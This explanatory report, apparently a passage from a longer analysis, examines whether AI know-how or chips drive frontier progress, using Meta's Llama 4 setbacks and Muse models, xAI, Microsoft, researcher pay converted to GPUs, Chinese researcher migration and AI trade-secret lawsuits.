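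Users also suspected that Meta had inflated its published scores. VentureBeat described an unverified post, supposedly by a Meta researcher, alleging that managers had suggested mixing test questions into the training data. A Meta executive denied that the company had trained on test questions. But Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist at the time, later told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit" because the team had used different models for different tests, according to The Decoder.

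Meta never released its largest model, Llama 4 Behemoth. The company planned to release it in April, then postponed it to the autumn or later because engineers saw little improvement over earlier models, according to investingLive's (2025) summary of a Wall Street Journal article. People inside the company blamed problems in training. By August Meta had stopped working towards a public release.

A shortage of chips does not explain these results. By Meta's figures, Maverick's final training run took about 2.4 million GPU-hours, slightly fewer than DeepSeek-V3's 2.8 million. A fleet of 1.3 million GPUs could do that much computing in under two hours. Meta uses most of its GPUs to choose adverts and posts for its apps, so the Llama team had far fewer, but even a small share of the fleet would have allowed a much larger run.

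A lack of systems know-how is also an unlikely cause, since Meta had kept 16,384 GPUs training Llama 3 more than 90% of the time. That leaves model design, data and management. LeCun blamed Zuckerberg for pushing the team to move too fast, according to Windows Central, but LeCun is not neutral, since he has also called Meta's new AI chief young and inexperienced. Behemoth's faults may have spread to Maverick through the training method. Epoch AI notes that Meta trained some Llama 4 models by codistillation, in which a smaller model learns alongside a much larger one that is still being trained, and Behemoth was Maverick's teacher.

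Meta's earlier success makes the failure more surprising. SemiAnalysis rates Llama 3 70B and Llama 3.1 405B as the best open models when they were released, and Llama 3.1 405B came out only nine months before Llama 4. A company can evidently know how to train one generation of models well but not the next.

### The hiring campaign

In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for a 49% non-voting stake in Scale AI, a supplier of training data. Scale's founder, Alexandr Wang, became Meta's first chief AI officer, Fortune (2026) reported. Zuckerberg moved all the company's AI work into a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, and hired from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. According to Quartz's *Meta restructures AI teams to focus on superintelligence*, the recruits included Jack Rae, who had been a technical lead for pre-training Google's Gemini, and Shuchao Bi, who co-created OpenAI's GPT-4o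 voice mode.

Quartz reported signing bonuses of up to $100 million. SemiAnalysis reported in July 2025 that a typical offer to researchers joining Meta's new team was $200 million over four years, about 100 times what their peers earned. Some research leaders at OpenAI turned down offers of a billion dollars.

In August Meta reorganised its AI teams for the fourth time in six months, and some of its expensive new recruits quickly left or threatened to, according to *Zuckerberg’s AI hires disrupt Meta with swift exits and threats to leave*. Zuckerberg had told staff in June that the next generation of models would reach the frontier "in the next year or so".

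### How the new models compare

The new division released its first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) reports that nine months of changes to the model design, training method and data let the company match Llama 4 Maverick with less than a tenth of the compute. Meta estimated this by training a series of small models and fitting a scaling law to their results, so the figure for a full-size model could differ.

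A tenfold multiplier equals about ten months of progress at the leaders' pace, but the leaders also improved in the year between Maverick and Muse Spark. If their algorithms improved threefold, Meta gained a factor of 3.3 on them, or about five months. If they improved tenfold, which is Epoch AI's best guess with post-training included, Meta only kept pace. Maverick was also a weak model to start from, so part of Meta's gain only returned it to a level it had already reached.

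Artificial Analysis gave Muse Spark 52 points, behind only models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model* reports that Muse Spark did worse on a test of office tasks, scoring 1,427 against GPT-5.4's 1,676. SemiAnalysis was less impressed, because two open models from the same period, DeepSeek's V4 Pro and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, beat Muse Spark on most tests.

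Meta followed with a larger model, Muse Wonder, on 12 October 2026. According to Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026), the company trained it at Prometheus, a data centre with about a gigawatt of power. Nvidia's Blackwell racks use roughly 0.8 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, so a gigawatt could run at most 1.25 million H100-equivalents, and fewer once cooling is included. That upper limit is nearly half of ChinaTalk's estimate for the whole of China.

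The stronger version, Muse Wonder Full, scored 56 on the Artificial Analysis index, according to Hindustan Times' *Meta believes Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full models have touched the frontier*. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 53. The standard Muse Wonder scored 52, the same as Muse Spark in April. Artificial Analysis had probably made its index harder since then, because a larger, newer model would probably have scored higher on the same test.

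These scores put Meta among the leaders, though Griffin cautions in *Meta says new Muse model reaches AI frontier after aggressive push* (2026) that companies can game such tests. Zuckerberg called Muse Wonder "our first frontier model" in the company's third-quarter results (Meta, 2026).

### How much of the recovery came from the new staff

Meta changed its managers, researchers and chip supply in the same 15 months, so nobody can separate their effects. Gerut (2026), in *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*, reported that its capital spending nearly doubled in a year. That spending reached $34.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and TradingCenter.it's *Azioni Meta, ricavi in crescita e cassa negativa* gives the plan for the whole year as $135–145 billion. People also left, and LeCun says Zuckerberg lost confidence in everyone involved in Llama 4 and sidelined the whole organisation.

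Public knowledge also improved over the same period. DeepSeek published its V3 and R1 recipes a few months before Llama 4 came out, too late to change those models much but early enough to use in Muse Spark. Meta could have used the recipes even without its new hires.

DeepSeek and Moonshot are a rough control group for Meta. They had far fewer chips and much smaller pay packages, yet SemiAnalysis judged their models better than Muse Spark in spring 2026. So by then, Meta's new researchers had brought it back to a level that others reached with published methods, their own research and, according to American companies, distillation. By October, Meta had come close to the leaders with a much larger model.

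Meta first repaired its training recipe on small models, then used its chips to train larger models with the repaired recipe. Fortune (2026) describes this as a "scaling ladder", in which each generation confirms the method before the company trains a larger one. Meta credits Muse Wonder's bigger base models for its ability to handle tasks it had not been trained for, and chips made those models possible. Behemoth was also a very large model, so its failure suggests that the repair mattered too.

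Muse Spark came a little over nine months after Meta formed the new division, and Muse Wonder came six months later. Huawei's shortage of memory and factories will probably last into the 2030s. A shortage of know-how looks much quicker to fix, at least for a company that can hire its rivals' staff.

### xAI and Microsoft

Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023 with a small team of experienced researchers from companies such as Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft. The company then bought chips quickly, and in 2024 it built a cluster of 100,000 H100s in Memphis in about four months. It released Grok 3 in February 2025 and Grok 4 that July.

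Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Grok 4 was close to the best models of the day, only two years after xAI started. No new company could have learned to run 100,000 chips so quickly from published papers alone.

xAI paid for its speed in chips. GPT-5 scored at least as well as Grok 4 with about an eighth of the training compute, a difference worth nine months. Both compute estimates are uncertain, but they suggest that a company with enough chips can reach the frontier with methods well below the best.

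Staying at the frontier is harder than reaching it. By July 2026 xAI (by then SpaceXAI) was selling $26 billion a year of GPU capacity to Anthropic and Google, according to SemiAnalysis. At $2 per GPU-hour, that would pay for about 1.5 million GPUs running all year, though the real number is probably lower because newer chips cost more to rent. The rentals suggest that other companies could earn more from those chips than xAI could.

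Microsoft's investment in OpenAI gave it legal access to OpenAI's intellectual property, and it also had enormous data centres. It still did not produce a leading model of its own, and SemiAnalysis judges that it failed to make effective use of its access. This is only limited evidence that intellectual property and chips are not enough, because Microsoft could simply sell OpenAI's models, and until 2025 their contract restricted what it could train on its own.

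### What a researcher costs in chips

Pay offers give a rough measure of what companies think know-how is worth. The table converts some prices into GPUs at $30,000 each.

| What the money buys | Price | Equivalent in GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| A junior researcher at DeepSeek, for a year | $100,000–200,000 | 3–7 |
| A junior researcher at OpenAI or Anthropic, for a year | $350,000 | 12 |
| A typical Meta offer in 2025, over four years | $200 million | 6,700 |
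| The largest Meta offers, all refused | $1 billion | 33,000 |
| Meta's stake in Scale AI | $14.3 billion | 477,000 |
| Meta's capital spending in the third quarter of 2026 | $34.9 billion | 1.2 million |

The total bill for chips is much larger than the bill for people. If 50 researchers had accepted $200 million each, they would have cost Meta $2.5 billion a year, about 4% of its planned investment for 2025. A gain in efficiency applies to every chip a company uses, so it takes only a small one to justify such pay:

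**break-even gain = pay ÷ (number of GPUs × price per GPU)**

Meta's 1.3 million GPUs would cost about $39 billion, so a researcher paid $200 million has to make them only 0.5% more productive to justify the pay. If a tenth of the GPUs train language models, the researcher has to make that tenth 5% more productive. A researcher who brings one of the 1.2x improvements that Amodei calls routine is then worth several times their pay. The same researcher would have to make the 2,048 GPUs that trained DeepSeek-V3 more than four times as productive to justify the same pay.

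Companies with many chips can therefore outbid everyone else for the people who have such knowledge. A shortage of chips also makes it harder for a country's companies to hire the researchers who would help them use the few chips they have.

These prices are still a poor measure of what knowledge adds. Meta was bidding against OpenAI, which made counter-offers, so the price partly reflects how badly two rich companies wanted the same person. Hiring a competitor's researcher also hurts the competitor, and SemiAnalysis thinks Meta's offers raised its rivals' costs even when they failed. Reported figures may include shares that pay out only if the researcher stays or the company does well.

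The four-year offers suggest that Meta was paying for more than secrets, since OpenAI's recipe for o1 stayed secret for only about four months after the announcement. Meta presumably wanted people who could find the next method, recognise a bad training run early and persuade other good researchers to join. A stolen document cannot do these things, so paying $200 million for a researcher does not mean that the researcher's notes would be worth that much.

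DeepSeek's example is a reason not to infer too much from pay. Meta's typical offer of $50 million a year would have been enough to employ 250 to 500 of DeepSeek's junior researchers.

### Where Chinese researchers work

China trains more leading AI researchers than it employs. By the think tank MacroPolo's count, 47% of the top fifth of AI researchers in 2022 had earned their first degree in China, but only 28% worked there, while 42% worked in the United States. The share working in China was 11% in 2019, so Chinese employers have become much better at keeping researchers or attracting them back.

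Leading Chinese researchers who go to the United States mostly stay. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace followed 100 who were at American institutions in 2019 and found 87 still at American institutions in 2025.

Epoch AI thinks pay is part of the reason. Junior researchers at DeepSeek earn 50,000 to 100,000 yuan a month, paid 14 times a year. Their counterparts at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much, even after adjusting for lower prices in China. Epoch AI also cites anecdotes that Chinese researchers still see the United States as the most desirable place to work.

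A few returning researchers can nevertheless take a lot of know-how with them. Judging by Carnegie's figures, about 2% of Chinese researchers leave American institutions each year. At that rate, a company that employs 300 researchers from China would lose about seven a year, some to other countries. Seven people could take all the important algorithmic secrets, as well as their practical skill. Most would be changing jobs for ordinary reasons, and American policies that made Chinese researchers unwelcome would probably increase the number who go home.

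### Why the law does little to stop it

Samsung engineers went to prison over a recipe that investigators could identify in CXMT's files. Know-how that a researcher remembers is much harder to protect. California, where most leading American AI companies are based, does not let employers stop staff from joining a competitor. Chinese law lets employers do this for up to two years if they pay compensation.

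xAI tested the limits of trade secret law after eight of its engineers and executives left for OpenAI in summer 2025. It accused two of them, Xuechen Li and Jimmy Fraiture, of taking source code and other confidential material, and it sued OpenAI. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit in February 2026 but let xAI try again. According to Mondaq's *XAI V. OpenAI*, California courts reject the theory of "inevitable disclosure", which holds that someone in a similar new job is bound to use the old employer's secrets. xAI had to show that OpenAI itself had acquired, disclosed or used a secret, and an employee's possession of one was not enough.

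In its second attempt, xAI relied on a presentation that Li gave while OpenAI was recruiting him, in which he allegedly described the reinforcement learning and post-training techniques behind Grok 4. On 15 June Lin dismissed the case again, without letting xAI amend its complaint. She ruled that asking a new hire to talk about past work is not the same as encouraging theft, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026). Mondaq's *File First, Pay Later* explains that even if Li did reveal secrets, OpenAI only received them passively, and the law requires active conduct. In July OpenAI asked the court to make xAI pay more than $1 million of OpenAI's legal fees.

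Li's alleged presentation would have been a nearly ideal way to pass on an algorithmic secret, because a competent audience could learn from a few slides which method to try. It would have been illegal for OpenAI to use the secret, but xAI would have had to show that use from outside the company. Lin's ruling does not establish whether Li revealed anything or whether OpenAI used it.

A company has a better case when it can show that someone took files. Apple filed a suit on 10 July accusing OpenAI and two former Apple employees of taking its secrets. Apple alleges that one of them, the engineer Chang Liu, kept a company laptop, used a software flaw to get into its network after he had left, and downloaded dozens of confidential items. The law is therefore most useful for protecting chip designs, software and manufacturing recipes, which are too detailed to memorise.

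Employers who can't rely on the courts can make leaving expensive by spreading pay over four years, so part of a star researcher's pay is for keeping know-how inside the company. Lawsuits are also slow compared with how long an algorithmic secret stays useful. Grok 4 was already 11 months old when Lin issued her final ruling.
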